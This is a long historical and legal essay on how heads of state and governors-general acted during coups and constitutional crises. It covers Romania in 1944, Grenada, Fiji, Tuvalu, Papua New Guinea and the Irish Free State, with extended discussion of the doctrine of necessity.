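By 1944 King Michael of Romania was in secret contact with officers at his court and the leaders of the opposition parties, including the Communists. They planned to remove the dictator, Ion Antonescu, in late August, and hurried after a Soviet breakthrough on the 20th. On the afternoon of 23 August Antonescu came to the palace. Michael asked him to make an armistice at once, and when he refused, a captain and a few soldiers arrested him and locked him in a strongroom. Michael appointed General Constantin Sănătescu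 prime minister and announced on the radio that night that Romania would stop fighting the Allies.

Army commanders sided with King Michael almost at once. When German forces attacked Bucharest, Romanian troops defeated them within days, and Romania joined the war against Germany. The soldiers' orders matched their oath to the king, and few of them wanted to die for a front that had already collapsed. Within hours of Antonescu's arrest, Michael had also replaced him with a general who had helped plan it.

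King Michael's authority in Romania did not last, because he had no power over the Soviet troops who then occupied the country. In August 1945 he asked Petru Groza, the prime minister whom the Soviets had made him appoint, to resign. Groza refused. Michael stopped signing decrees for several months, but the government carried on without his signature. It later forced him to abdicate, on 30 December 1947.

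### What made soldiers obey

| | Formal claim on the army | Allies ready to act | Soldiers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, October 1922 | Command under the 1848 constitution | Cabinet and Rome garrison | The king gave no order |
| Italy, July 1943 | The same, though Mussolini held wartime command | Army staff, carabinieri, some Fascist leaders | Obeyed |
| Romania, August 1944 | Title of head of the army | Court officers and party leaders | Obeyed |
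| Greece, December 1967 | Formal command | Generals in the north | Junior officers arrested the generals |
| Spain, February 1981 | Supreme command, with countersignature | Nobody beforehand; officials and joint chiefs within hours | Most commanders held back |

The Italian and Romanian kings succeeded partly because their countries were losing a war and officers had prepared the arrest. Juan Carlos had neither advantage, so Spain is the best evidence that a king's personal standing can restrain an army. His order was also the easiest to obey, since he was asking most of the generals to do nothing. Constantine, by contrast, needed soldiers to march against a government he had sworn in.

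A king's standing in the army also makes him useful to plotters. Juan Carlos's grandfather, Alfonso XIII, accepted General Miguel Primo de Rivera's coup in 1923. Armada's scheme depended on officers believing that Juan Carlos would do the same, and Milans apparently believed it. A governor-general seldom has a personal following in the army, and so is less useful to plotters but also less able to stop them. Belda Pérez-Pedrero thinks the Spanish Crown has moved closer to that position. He argues that Spaniards now accept the king's moral authority more widely than they did in 1981 but leave no room for him to command.

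## What can a governor-general do after a coup?

Juan Carlos could phone generals who were inclined to obey him, but Sir Paul Scoon of Grenada in 1983 and Ratu Sir Penaia Ganilau of Fiji in 1987 had no such following. Soldiers removed the government in each country and left the governor-general in place. After American troops drove the soldiers out of Grenada, Scoon governed for about a year, and then the country held an election. Ganilau tried to govern alongside the colonel who staged the coup, but within five months the colonel had made Fiji a republic.

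### Why Grenada's revolutionaries kept the governor-general

In March 1979 Maurice Bishop's Marxist party, the New Jewel Movement, overthrew Grenada's prime minister, Sir Eric Gairy. Bishop's government suspended the constitution and ruled by decree, but kept the Queen as head of state and Scoon, whom Gairy had chosen the year before, as governor-general. Joseph, a Grenadian writer, finds this paradoxical because the suspended constitution had given the governor-general executive authority.

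Twomey's explanation is that a new regime needs recognition from other countries only if the state itself has changed, so a regime that keeps the same head of state doesn't need it. British diplomats explained this to coup leaders, partly to spare their own government an awkward decision. Twomey found no sign in the British files that anyone worried about the Queen taking advice from ministers who answered to no parliament. Caribbean ministers who met after the coup also treated Scoon's continued presence as an important factor, according to *Non Intervention and Intervention*.

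In September 1983 Bishop agreed to share the leadership with his deputy, Bernard Coard, and then changed his mind. The party expelled him and put him under house arrest. On 19 October a crowd freed him and went with him to the army's headquarters at Fort Rupert. Troops sent by Coard's faction retook the fort, killing about 40 people, and shot Bishop and seven colleagues against a wall. General Hudson Austin took charge as head of a Revolutionary Military Council, which ordered a four-day curfew and told soldiers to shoot anyone who broke it.

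### Who asked for the invasion?

On 21 October the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, a group of small islands that included Grenada, decided to remove the military council by force and to ask the United States for help. American troops landed on 25 October with a few hundred soldiers from Caribbean countries. The governments involved justified the invasion by citing a letter from Scoon, dated 24 October, that asked for their help.

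*'A Somewhat Lethargic Approach'* (Williams, 2023) reconstructs what Scoon said from declassified British documents and interviews. On the weekend before the invasion, David Montgomery, Britain's deputy high commissioner in Barbados, visited Scoon and asked whether he would support a military intervention, for example by broadcasting to the people once troops had secured the country. Scoon replied that the council would probably have him "eliminated" if he openly challenged it, so he doubted he could ask for outside help. He said that short of that he would do whatever was required of him, and Montgomery did not report any invitation to intervene.

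Tom Adams, the prime minister of Barbados and the invasion's main advocate in the region, treated this answer as an oral request, with a written one to follow once troops had reached Scoon. According to Williams, Barbadian and Jamaican officials produced the letter. If so, the date on it is false, because American commandos did not reach Scoon until after the landings had begun.

Scoon remembered it differently. Williams notes that in Scoon's 2003 memoir, he wrote that Montgomery had suggested a written invitation. Scoon recalled thinking this too risky, but being content for the message Montgomery carried to count as a request for the time being. Davison's obituary, *Sir Paul Scoon* (2013), reports that Scoon thought Washington had probably faked the letter, though he confirmed having asked for help orally. Montgomery's report deserves more weight than a memoir written twenty years later.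 Montgomery favoured military action himself, so he had little reason to leave out a request for it.

*The Grenada invasion, international law and the Scoon invitation* (2013) concludes that Scoon genuinely supported the operation but neither initiated the oral invitation nor wrote the formal one, and that the invitation did not make the invasion legal. The invitation did not cause the invasion. On 21 October, before Montgomery's visit, Adams had already told the British high commissioner that Scoon could be used to justify it afterwards if necessary. By the next day, President Ronald Reagan was close to a decision.

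### Scoon's year in charge

On 31 October Scoon declared a state of emergency and took over executive power. The British government had opposed the invasion, but the next day it told parliament that it saw no reason to disagree with his view that this was legally proper under section 57 of the 1973 constitution (Hansard, 1983). His newly arrived British legal adviser told the New Statesman that the Queen was at the top, Scoon was below her, and below him was a large gap.

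Scoon appointed an advisory council to fill the gap. He wanted technocrats and no politicians, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Grenadan team set to take shape*, and he said he did not want to be prime minister. He also wrote to the United Nations about the credentials of Grenada's ambassador, whom Bishop's government had appointed, and the secretary-general noted that a head of state may revoke them (Hansard 1983). About a year later he brought the constitution back into force, and Grenadians voted in December 1984. Most had welcomed the invasion, with 91 per cent in favour in a CBS News poll.

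### The murder trial and the doctrine of necessity

Prosecutors charged nineteen people, including Coard and Austin, with murdering Bishop and the others. The accused argued that the High Court had no power to try them. Under the 1973 constitution, Grenada had shared a regional court with its neighbours. That court stopped operating in Grenada after the 1979 coup, and Bishop's government set up its own courts by decree. The accused said that a decree could not replace a court that the constitution protected, and that Scoon had no power to keep the decree in force after Bishop's death. Their argument implied that Grenada had no lawful court.

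The chief justice, Sir Archibald Nedd, rejected the argument in November 1984, according to McIntosh's *Legitimacy, Validity and the Doctrine of Necessity*. Nedd held that a country must have courts, so necessity justified both Bishop's decree and Scoon's proclamation continuing it. The three appeal judges agreed that necessity made the court valid, but their president, J. O. F. Haynes, stressed that this was only until the elected government could bring back the regional court. One of the three also thought that Bishop's government had become lawful by the time it fell, which Haynes denied. McIntosh calls the decision "deeply flawed" and thinks the judges misunderstood the legal questions. The judges were also in an awkward position because the decree they were ruling on had created their own court.

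*A Coup by Another Name?* (Ghai, 1990) traces the modern doctrine of necessity to Pakistan in 1955. The governor-general had dissolved the assembly that was writing the constitution, and then claimed emergency powers to validate laws. By three votes to two, the country's highest court held that he had no constitutional power to do this but that necessity excused it. The majority took his account of the facts as given, including his claim that the assembly had lost the people's confidence. One dissenting judge objected that the old English precedents were a poor guide for a country governed by representative institutions.

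Later courts were more careful. In 1964 judges in Cyprus upheld a law that reorganised the courts after the Turkish judges had boycotted them, but only because the remedy was proportionate and temporary. Haynes went further and set five conditions for any act that relies on necessity, which the Court of Appeal of Fiji's *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001) reproduces:

- exceptional circumstances that the constitution does not provide for must require immediate action to protect some vital function of the state;
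- no other reasonable course of action must be available;
- the act must be reasonably necessary for peace, order and good government, and must go no further than that;
- it must not impair the just rights of citizens under the constitution;
- its sole effect and intention must not be to strengthen the revolution.

Whoever relies on necessity has to prove all five, and the act stays valid only as long as the necessity lasts.

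### Two coups in Fiji

In April 1987 a coalition with strong support from Fiji's Indian population won 28 of the 52 seats in the lower house, ending 17 years of government by the Alliance Party, led by indigenous Fijian chiefs. On 14 May Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka entered parliament with about ten soldiers and arrested the new prime minister, Timoci Bavadra, and his cabinet. Rabuka was third in command of an army of 2,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Fiji Leader Backs Coup; Ousted Premier Asks Calm*. He later said his main aim was to keep indigenous Fijians politically dominant.

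Ganilau condemned the coup, declared an emergency and took over executive authority. As commander-in-chief, he ordered the soldiers to return to their lawful allegiance. They ignored him and stopped radio stations from repeating his statement. Preston wrote in the Sydney Morning Herald that the Queen spoke to him by radio link and reportedly urged him to stand firm. The judges promised him their loyalty. Yet Ghai records that Ganilau secretly swore in Rabuka as head of the government on 17 May. He refused to swear in Rabuka's ministers only after that.

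On 19 May Ganilau announced that he could not restore the existing parliament. He dissolved it, declared the posts of prime minister and ministers vacant, and said he would govern with his own advisers until an election. The army released Bavadra that evening. Alliance politicians and indigenous Fijians dominated the 19-member council of advisers, in which Rabuka took charge of home affairs and the armed forces. Ganilau offered Bavadra's coalition two seats, which it declined. He also granted Rabuka an amnesty.

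Ganilau set up a committee to revise the constitution, but its members split, mainly over how much power to reserve for indigenous Fijians. He then brought the coalition and the Alliance together for talks at Deuba. On 22 September they agreed on a caretaker government chaired by Ganilau, with equal numbers from each side. Rabuka staged his second coup on 25 September, before the two sides could divide up the ministries. At talks on 5 October he offered to return executive authority to Ganilau if both parties accepted his constitutional demands, according to The Press' *Last bid to solve Fiji crisis fails* (1987). The coalition refused. Rabuka declared a republic two days later, and Ganilau resigned on 15 October.

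### Did Ganilau complete the coup's work?

Bavadra's coalition argued that Ganilau had completed Rabuka's coup. Rabuka had arrested the government, but Ganilau formally removed it and dissolved the parliament in which it had a majority. The coalition sued him on 29 May, arguing that he could not dissolve parliament without the prime minister's advice and had no right to make an agreement with people who had seized power unlawfully. In August a judge refused his request to dismiss the case, but the coalition withdrew it as a gesture of goodwill after the Deuba talks, so no court decided it.

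The coalition was plainly right about the text of Fiji's constitution, which spelled out the governor-general's reserve powers. He could dismiss a prime minister only after the house had passed a vote of no confidence. He could dissolve parliament without advice only after such a vote, or if the office of prime minister was vacant and nobody could command a majority. Neither condition had been met. Ganilau therefore needed the doctrine of necessity to justify his actions, and his proclamation of amnesty referred to "extra-legal powers".

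The table applies Haynes's conditions to the governors-general of Grenada and Fiji. The Grenadian judges ruled only on Scoon's proclamation about the courts, so the table's other assessments of Grenada are a matter of judgement. Its assessments of Fiji largely follow Ghai.

| Condition | Grenada, 1983–84 | Fiji, May–September 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency outside the constitution | Met. The prime minister was dead and parliament had not met since 1979 | Met. Soldiers had arrested the cabinet |
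| No other reasonable course | Probably met. There was no elected government to restore | Not met for the dissolution, since Ganilau could simply have left parliament unsummoned |
| No more than necessary | Mostly met, though the election took 13 months | Not met. Ganilau promoted Rabuka and let the army grow to 5,500 men |
| Respect for citizens' rights | Arguable. The murder suspects lost access to the constitution's own court | Not met. Police and soldiers used the emergency rules mainly against the coalition's supporters |
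| Not strengthening the revolution | Met | Not met in effect, whatever he intended |

The timing of the dissolution is the strongest evidence against Ganilau. He had justified taking power by saying that his ministers were under arrest and could not advise him, but he dismissed them on the day the army released them.

In the governor-general's defence, he had no force of his own, and the soldiers had ignored his first order. According to Ghai, even the coalition did not want him to resign, because it thought only he was likely to achieve a settlement and feared what the extremists would do without him. Peter Thomson, who wrote a book about the events, maintains in Fijivillage's *Governor General Was Against 1987 Coup* that he opposed the coup and worked to get a proper government in place.

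Ghai thinks that Ganilau could have tried harder to send the army back to barracks, because he was Rabuka's own high chief and Rabuka professed loyalty to the chiefs. That is possible, but Rabuka defied his chief on 14 May and again in September. Ghai makes a narrower and more convincing point that Ganilau could not make Rabuka give up power but did not have to dissolve parliament or grant an amnesty, both of which made it harder to restore the elected government. The coalition's complaint is therefore sound about May but not about September, when Ganilau negotiated an agreement that would have given the coalition half the ministries, and Rabuka had to stage a second coup to stop it.

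### Recognition without force

"I need the Governor-General for the international community," Rabuka told the Guardian in May 1987. With Ganilau as governor-general, friendly governments could keep dealing with Fiji, civil servants could keep obeying orders, and the Queen had a representative to listen to. When Bavadra flew to London in June, the Queen refused to see him, and the Palace said she was acting on the governor-general's advice. Twomey points out that this meant accepting that Bavadra was no longer her responsible adviser.

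Scoon's office provided the same things, a continuous legal authority that other governments would accept and a person who could call an election. But the American and Caribbean governments that had rescued Scoon wanted a return to elected government, while Rabuka did not want the coalition back. Neither governor-general could have imposed an election on an army that opposed it.

The Queen could withdraw her recognition, as she did in October 1987. Ganilau had come to support reserving the main offices of state and a permanent parliamentary majority for indigenous Fijians. He also backed a plan for her to change Fiji's constitution herself, using a supposed royal power, but she refused to see the emissary who brought it. Through her private secretary, she pressed Ganilau to resign, and stated that his resignation ended her role as Queen of Fiji. Twomey says it was the first time she had given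 up a country without advice from responsible ministers. Her withdrawal did not remove Rabuka from power. Ganilau stayed in the official residence and later became president of the republic, with Rabuka in the cabinet.

### Fiji's ruling on the coup of 2000

Fiji had a president instead of a governor-general by its next coup, but the legal problem was the same. On 19 May 2000 George Speight and his armed supporters seized parliament and took the prime minister, Mahendra Chaudhry, and most of the cabinet hostage. The president, Ratu Sir Kamisese Mara, declared an emergency. He then appointed a minister who was still free as acting prime minister and, on that minister's advice, prorogued parliament for six months. The minister then stepped down. On 29 May the military commander, Commodore Frank Bainimarama, took power and abolished the constitution by decree. He installed an interim civilian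 government in July, as the hostage crisis ended. Chandrika Prasad, a citizen who had held no public office, asked the courts to declare that the constitution was still in force.

On 1 March 2001 the Court of Appeal of Fiji agreed with him. It found that the doctrine of necessity covered emergency action, because the constitution let the president declare an emergency only on the cabinet's advice and the cabinet was being held hostage. Bainimarama could lawfully have imposed martial law until the hostages were free and order had returned. But the doctrine could not justify permanently changing a constitution, let alone abolishing it.

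The judges then asked whether the new regime had become lawful simply by succeeding. The regime had to prove that it was firmly established without a rival, and that people obeyed it because they accepted it, not out of fear. The interim government had ruled for only seven months and without an election. Chaudhry's coalition still claimed 44 of the 71 seats and was willing to return. Emergency rules prevented public protest, and officials had forbidden civil servants to wear blue in support of democracy. Ordinary acts of government since the coup could still stand if they were needed to keep the state running, did not impair constitutional rights and did not directly help the people who had seized power.

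The court also declared that parliament still existed, because Mara had only prorogued it. The judges could not have said this if he had dissolved it, as Ganilau had done in 1987.

The interim government had promised to promote a return to constitutional rule if it lost. But the new president dismissed the prime minister, dissolved parliament and reappointed the interim government as caretakers, according to a later judgment on PacLII, an online library of Pacific law. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Landmark and Limitations* (2019) calls the 2001 ruling a landmark on necessity. Twomey, in *The Fijian coup cases*, observes that ruling on a coup may be self-defeating for a court.

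Bainimarama staged another coup in 2006, and he and the president defended it partly on grounds of necessity. In April 2009 the Court of Appeal rejected the defence, allowing the president to rely on necessity only to appoint a caretaker prime minister who would advise an election. The coup's leaders then abolished the constitution and dismissed the judges.

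## How did Papua New Guinea and Tuvalu settle who governed?

In Papua New Guinea in 2011 and Tuvalu in 2013, two politicians claimed to be prime minister at the same time, and the governor-general had to deal with one of them. Neither country had a coup, whereas soldiers had started the crises in Grenada and Fiji. Tuvalu's governor-general, Sir Iakoba Italeli, summoned parliament against the prime minister's wishes, and its members settled the question by voting the prime minister out. Sir Michael Ogio, the governor-general of Papua New Guinea, had no power to act on his own. He recognised one prime minister and then, five days later, the other. The dispute went on until the country elected a new parliament in mid-2012.

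### What Tuvalu's constitution allowed

Tuvalu has fewer than 11,000 people and a parliament of 15 members, who elect the prime minister. Unlike Australia, it wrote down what its head of state may do. Under the constitution of Tuvalu (1986), which was still in force in 2013, the head of state had only the functions that the text prescribed, and the governor-general performed them. Several provisions mattered in 2013:

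| Provision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Section 116 | Parliament meets when the head of state appoints, on the cabinet's advice, with less than 12 months between sessions |
| Schedule 1, section 17 | A head of state who certifies that following advice is "impracticable" may act "in his own deliberate judgment" |
| Section 63 | The prime minister loses office if a no-confidence motion wins "a majority of the total membership of Parliament" |
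| Section 64 | The head of state may remove a prime minister who is medically unfit, after doctors have reported |
| Section 55 | The sovereign may remove the governor-general "with or without cause" on the prime minister's advice, given after confidential consultation with members |

The meaning of "impracticable" had already come before the courts. In May 2003 Tuvalu's government lost its majority in a by-election while parliament was not sitting, and eight of the 15 members wrote to the governor-general that they were ready to govern. The cabinet advised him to summon parliament for 4 November, a few weeks before the 12-month limit. The eight went to court, relying on the reasoning in a 1994 Solomon Islands case that a prime minister who admits he has no majority cannot insist that the governor-general follow his advice.

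Tuvalu's chief justice refused to apply that reasoning in the High Court case *Amasone v Attorney General* (2003). He held that only a vote in parliament could show that a prime minister had lost its confidence, so a governor-general could not decide this, however strong the evidence. But the constitution also required everyone to apply it to achieve "fair and democratic government". If the evidence suggested that the cabinet was delaying parliament to escape defeat, the governor-general could find it impracticable to follow the cabinet's advice. He would certify this in writing, consult whomever he thought proper, set a date for parliament to meet, and report to the cabinet and the Speaker. The court could not order him to do any of this, but it held that he could not ignore reliable information.

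The ruling stretches the word "impracticable". The constitution's short title for section 17 refers to the impracticability of obtaining advice, which suggests a cabinet that nobody can reach, but this cabinet had given clear advice. The ruling's merit is that the governor-general decides only that the members should vote soon, leaving them to decide who governs. It had no immediate effect, however. Two weeks later the prime minister had still not recalled parliament, according to RNZ's *Tuvalu's Chief Justice could convene Parliament if PM continues to refuse* (2003).

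### Telavi's delays

Lotoala Metia, Tuvalu's finance minister, died on 21 December 2012, leaving Willy Telavi's government and the opposition with seven members each. Telavi was also the minister responsible for elections, and he did not call a by-election for Metia's seat on the island of Nukufetau. He said that the island's traditional assembly, which had feuded bitterly with Metia, might intimidate voters. The island's leaders assured him that it was peaceful and offered to accept extra police. They also pointed out that he had previously arranged a by-election on another island, Nui, within about a month.

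On 24 May 2013 the High Court of Tuvalu (2013) quashed Telavi's refusal. The chief justice, Sir Gordon Ward, accepted that Telavi's fears were genuine and found no proof of bad faith. But the constitution required a by-election "as soon as practicable", which Ward read as a limit on delay, and Telavi had done nothing to make a fair vote possible. Ward gave him five days to issue the notice and required a poll within the following 28 days. The opposition's candidate won on 28 June, giving the opposition eight seats to seven.

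Telavi then declined to recall parliament, which had last met in December. "We only need to hold Parliament if there's something to discuss," he told Radio Australia, according to Pacific Media Watch's *TUVALU* (2013). He could have waited until December 2013 under the 12-month rule. On 3 July Italeli summoned parliament for 30 July. Italeli must have known about the 2003 ruling, because he was attorney-general at the time and therefore the formal respondent in the case.

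Telavi complained that Italeli had stepped in only five days after the by-election, and said a small country could have settled the matter by talking. The complaint has some basis in the constitution, whose preamble names "agreement, courtesy and the search for consensus" among Tuvalu's guiding principles. But Telavi had already kept a seat empty for six months, and Italeli gave him almost four more weeks before parliament met.

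When parliament met on 30 July, Telavi moved to dissolve it and lost by eight votes to five. The health minister, Taom Tanukale, then resigned his seat. The next day the Speaker, Sir Kamuta Latasi, adjourned parliament until a by-election could fill the seat. He held that members could not vote on confidence while a constituency had no representative. RNZ's *Tuvalu opposition claims country in crisis* (2013) estimated the break at about six weeks. Telavi was responsible for calling that by-election too.

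The Speaker's argument fails because a new member for Nui could not have prevented Telavi's defeat. A no-confidence motion needed eight votes in the 15-seat parliament whether or not every seat was full, and the opposition had eight.

Ward reached the same conclusion on 1 August, in the High Court of Tuvalu's *Parliamentray Rules of Procedure; ex parte Originating Summons by Attorney General* (2013). The attorney-general had applied to him that day. The Speaker had agreed the statement of facts, but Ward heard no opposing argument. He declared that Latasi could not use a vacancy as grounds to refuse a debate or a vote. He also upheld both of Italeli's summonses, the one of 3 July and a new one ordering parliament to sit on 2 August.

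### Two dismissals on one day

By then Telavi and Italeli had each tried to dismiss the other. Telavi announced that he was removing Italeli and wrote to the Queen. Italeli issued a proclamation removing Telavi and made the opposition leader, Enele Sopoaga, caretaker prime minister.

Reports differ on whether Telavi or Italeli acted first. AFP reported that Telavi was responding to his own dismissal. Taukelina Finikaso, an opposition member, and Twomey both place Telavi's announcement before the dismissal. Telavi's own account fits their version better. He told Radio Australia that he had tried to see Italeli, gathered from a security message that Italeli had no time for him, and returned to his cabinet, which decided on Italeli's removal. He did not mention having been dismissed by then.

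Only the Queen could remove Italeli, so Telavi could not do it by announcement. Telavi also had to consult the members of parliament confidentially before advising her, but in his account he mentioned only his cabinet. An official in the governor-general's office told AFP that Italeli stayed in office until the Queen confirmed the removal, and she had given no sign of her view.

The Queen's silence might not have protected Italeli for long. Under section 53, if the head of state did not act on binding advice within seven days, the law treated the advice as carried out. Read literally, that rule could have ended Italeli's term about a week later, if Telavi's advice was valid. The job would then have passed to Latasi, the Speaker who had just blocked the vote, unless somebody had been appointed to act in Italeli's place. Twomey observes that a governor-general always wins a race with a prime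 minister to remove the other, because a dismissal takes effect at once, but the seven-day rule qualifies this in Tuvalu. Italeli was safe because parliament met the next day.

The governor-general's own dismissal of Telavi had little support in the text either. Telavi insisted that the governor-general had no reserve power to remove him, according to RNZ's *Ousted Tuvalu PM feels blameless over last week's crisis* (2013), and he was probably right. Section 64 covers only medical unfitness. Section 17 lets the governor-general act without advice where another provision requires advice, but no provision lets anyone dismiss a healthy prime minister on advice, so section 17 did not apply. The choice of Sopoaga is just as hard to justify, because section 71 keeps the outgoing cabinet in office as caretakers until the members elect a new prime minister.

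Finikaso defended Italeli in RNZ's *Tensions rise in Tuvalu as parliament meets against PM's wishes* (2013), saying that the people had to rely on the governor-general's judgement if the Speaker and the government would not follow the constitution. This argument from necessity is weak under the conditions that Haynes set in Grenada, because Italeli had another course. He could have summoned parliament again and left the attorney-general to ask the court about the Speaker's ruling, and both happened within a day. But Italeli could not be sure that Ward would rule so quickly, or that Telavi and Latasi would obey his ruling.

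Parliament sat on 2 August and argued about whether the proclamation was legal. It then passed the no-confidence motion by eight votes to four, according to Rulers' *August 2013* (2013), an online chronology. RNZ reported the vote as eight to five, the same margin by which members elected Sopoaga prime minister that weekend.

Ward had postponed two of the attorney-general's questions, evidently about the rival dismissals, until other parties could reply, and he seems never to have answered them. The new government was in no hurry for an answer because, as Finikaso explained in RNZ's *New Tuvalu government waits on a legal decision* (2013), parliament had legally removed Telavi by its vote. The courts have therefore backed the Tuvalu governor-general's power to summon parliament, but not a power to dismiss a prime minister.

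In 2023 Tuvalu adopted a new constitution that keeps the section 17 exception but no longer makes the Speaker the automatic stand-in for the governor-general. It also bans no-confidence votes in the first 12 months after an election and the last 12 before a dissolution. The review committee justified the ban as a source of stability, according to Islands Business' *Tuvalu Parliament unanimously approves new amended Constitution*. In those periods a governor-general could still summon parliament, but its members could not hold a no-confidence vote like the one that ended the 2013 crisis. Telavi faced a general election in 2014, so under the new rule he would not have had to stall much longer.

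### Papua New Guinea's two prime ministers

Sir Michael Somare, the prime minister of Papua New Guinea, went into hospital in Singapore in March 2011. In June his family announced that he was not expected to return to work. On 2 August parliament voted by 70 to 24 to declare his office vacant (Head, 2011, *Constitutional crisis erupts in Papua New Guinea*) and elected Peter O'Neill. It had not passed a motion of no confidence or obtained the report from two doctors that the constitution requires before a prime minister can be removed for illness. Somare came home in September and said he was fit to finish his term. The government of East Sepik, his home province, asked the Supreme Court to rule on O'Neill's election.

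On 10 November the cabinet met under O'Neill's deputy, Belden Namah, and Ogio then signed an order suspending the chief justice, Sir Salamo Injia, according to Devpolicy's *Crises compounded* (2011). Injia's court was about to decide whether that cabinet held office lawfully. Because the governor-general must follow advice, Ogio had no discretion to refuse. The cabinet dropped the suspension after an outcry.

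On Monday 12 December the Supreme Court held by three to two that Somare's office had never been vacant, and ordered his return. Parliament responded by electing O'Neill again with 69 votes. *GG ousted* (Nicholas, 2011) dates this vote to the same day, while CSIS's *Constitutional Crisis Erupts in Papua New Guinea* dates it to the next. On Tuesday afternoon O'Neill and 60 other members broke through a police barricade at the residence of the governor-general, Ogio, and demanded to see him. Through his secretary, Ogio urged the two sides to sort the matter out themselves, according to RNZ's *PNG crisis continues* (2011).

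On the morning of 14 December, Governor-General Ogio swore in Somare's ministers, explaining that he was "duty-bound" to give effect to the Supreme Court's orders (Raitano 2011, *GG declares Somare PM*). Parliament had called on him to swear in O'Neill at two o'clock, but he refused, and at about three it suspended him. The Speaker, Jeffery Nape, who had allowed the August vote, automatically became acting governor-general. He swore in O'Neill and signed papers dismissing the ministers Ogio had appointed that morning. The country now had two prime ministers, two cabinets, two governors-general and two police chiefs.

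On 19 December Ogio declared that swearing in Somare had been "wrong and invalid", according to World Socialist Web Site's *PNG constitutional crisis* (2011). Ogio regained his office the same day.

### Whose advice?

In Papua New Guinea the governor-general appoints the prime minister "in accordance with a decision of the Parliament" and otherwise acts on the advice of the cabinet or another body named in law. This works as long as everyone agrees who the cabinet is. In December 2011 Governor-General Ogio faced both a court order restoring the prime minister parliament had chosen in 2007 and a new parliamentary vote for someone else. He had to choose between them, but the constitution gave him no discretion and no guidance on how to choose.

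Ogio's first choice was the better one in law. Courts decide whether an office is legally vacant, and if Somare had never lost the post, parliament had no vacancy to fill in December either. In The Conversation's *Volatile times as rivals claim throne in Papua New Guinea*, Anthony Regan, a Papua New Guinea specialist at the Australian National University, thought the ruling seemed to have swayed Ogio.

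O'Neill's supporters replied that parliament makes governments and that the judges had intruded on its work. Their practical case was strong, since only about 20 of the 109 members backed Somare and he could hardly have governed. But the judges had held that parliament must follow the constitution's procedure to change the prime minister, not that it lacked the power to do so. With such a large majority, O'Neill's supporters had less excuse than most for skipping that procedure.

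The law did not change between Ogio's two decisions, but he lost his office in the meantime. O'Neill controlled parliament, the public service and most of the police, while Somare's cabinet met in a hotel. In Ogio's defence, holding out would have achieved little, because Nape would have gone on signing whatever O'Neill's ministers gave him.

The dispute spread to the army on 26 January 2012. Yaura Sasa, a retired colonel who said that Somare had appointed him commander of the defence force, led 20 or 30 soldiers in seizing the serving commander, Brigadier General Francis Agwi. The mutiny collapsed the same day, and the authorities charged Sasa. In May the Supreme Court ruled for Somare a second time. Namah burst into the court to have the chief justice arrested, and parliament elected O'Neill yet again. Voting in the general election began on 23 June. O'Neill's party won 27 of the 111 seats,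 more than any other, and the new parliament made him prime minister with Somare's support.

### Why one crisis took days and the other months

Italeli's power to summon parliament does not explain the difference, because it would have been of no use to Ogio. Papua New Guinea's parliament was already sitting, and nobody doubted which man it preferred. The dispute there was between parliament and the court. In Tuvalu the court and the majority in parliament were on the same side, and the only obstacle was that the prime minister and the Speaker were preventing a vote.

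A power to force an election would have been more useful to Ogio, because voters were the only authority that both sides in Papua New Guinea eventually accepted. But an election would have been slow to arrange. A month before the ruling, Devpolicy estimated that the remaining preparations for the 2012 election, including work on the electoral rolls, could take five months.

Papua New Guinea's governor-general was also easier to remove than Tuvalu's. Parliament suspended Ogio in an afternoon, and the Speaker was ready to replace him. In Tuvalu, Telavi had to write to the Queen to seek the governor-general's removal, and he was out of office before she replied.

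## Can a government remove the person meant to check it?

Telavi could not dismiss Italeli himself and had to ask the Queen to do it. Most prime ministers who want a new governor-general are in the same position. The governor-general is appointed by the monarch and serves at the monarch's pleasure, and the monarch acts on the prime minister's advice. The Referendum Taskforce (1999), the officials who prepared Australia's vote on becoming a republic, noted that the Australian constitution lists no grounds for removal, so a prime minister can advise removal at any time. No Australian governor-general had lost office that way by then, though an Irish one in effect had in 1932.

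### James McNeill and the Irish Free State

The Irish Free State left the United Kingdom in 1922 but kept the King and had a governor-general, an office many Irish people saw as a relic of British rule. Éamon de Valera, who became head of government in 1932, wanted to abolish the office, which James McNeill had held since 1928.

De Valera's government and McNeill quarrelled over manners. UCD Cultural Heritage Collections' *A considered policy* (2025), which draws on archives at University College Dublin, recounts that two ministers walked out of a reception on 23 April when McNeill arrived. De Valera called this regrettable but would not apologise. By late May his government had also asked McNeill not to act as governor-general in welcoming visitors to a Catholic congress in Dublin in June. On 7 July McNeill threatened to publish their letters and wrote, "I know that you can have me removed".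 Joseph Walshe, the senior official for external affairs, had assured de Valera that no governor-general "with a grain of sanity" would publish, according to Documents on Irish Foreign Policy. McNeill published the letters. He told the King's private secretary, Sir Clive Wigram, that he would save himself trouble by resigning but that it was not the more honourable way to serve the King.

British ministers no longer had any say in removing the Irish governor-general. In *Memorandum from Joseph P. Walshe to Eamon de Valera (Dublin)* (1932), Walshe traced the change through each governor-general's commission. A British minister had countersigned the first, in 1922, and nobody had countersigned McNeill's. De Valera would countersign the next, because an imperial conference in 1930 had recognised each dominion government's exclusive right to advise the King about its governor-general. John Hearne,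 the department's legal adviser, drafted the advice to end McNeill's appointment. In *Handwritten memorandum from John J. Hearne to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)* (1932), he wrote that the removal required only the first paragraph of his draft.

De Valera's submission to the King was dated 9 September. George V did not refuse it but tried to get McNeill to resign instead. On 20 September he asked the Irish high commissioner in London to tell McNeill that it would be best to resign, according to *Telegram from Joseph P. Walshe to Seán Murphy (Geneva)* (1932). Nine days later McNeill was "still adamant against resigning", but Walshe expected him to give way if the King asked in person. On 3 October the King gave McNeill a long audience and then lunch, according to the Feilding Star's *Free State Sensation* (1932). That night the high commissioner announced that, on de Valera's advice, the King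 had approved of McNeill "relinquishing the office", according to the Rotorua Morning Post's *Official Statement* (1932).

McNeill left at the end of October, a few months early. The archive's post describes him as forcing the government to remove him, but the second part of UCD Cultural Heritage Collections' *A considered policy* (2025) states that de Valera withdrew the request and McNeill retired. In both accounts, he left because the government wanted him to go. According to a report in Papers Past, the Manchester Guardian called de Valera's grounds "flimsy and petty", but the King did not need to judge them.

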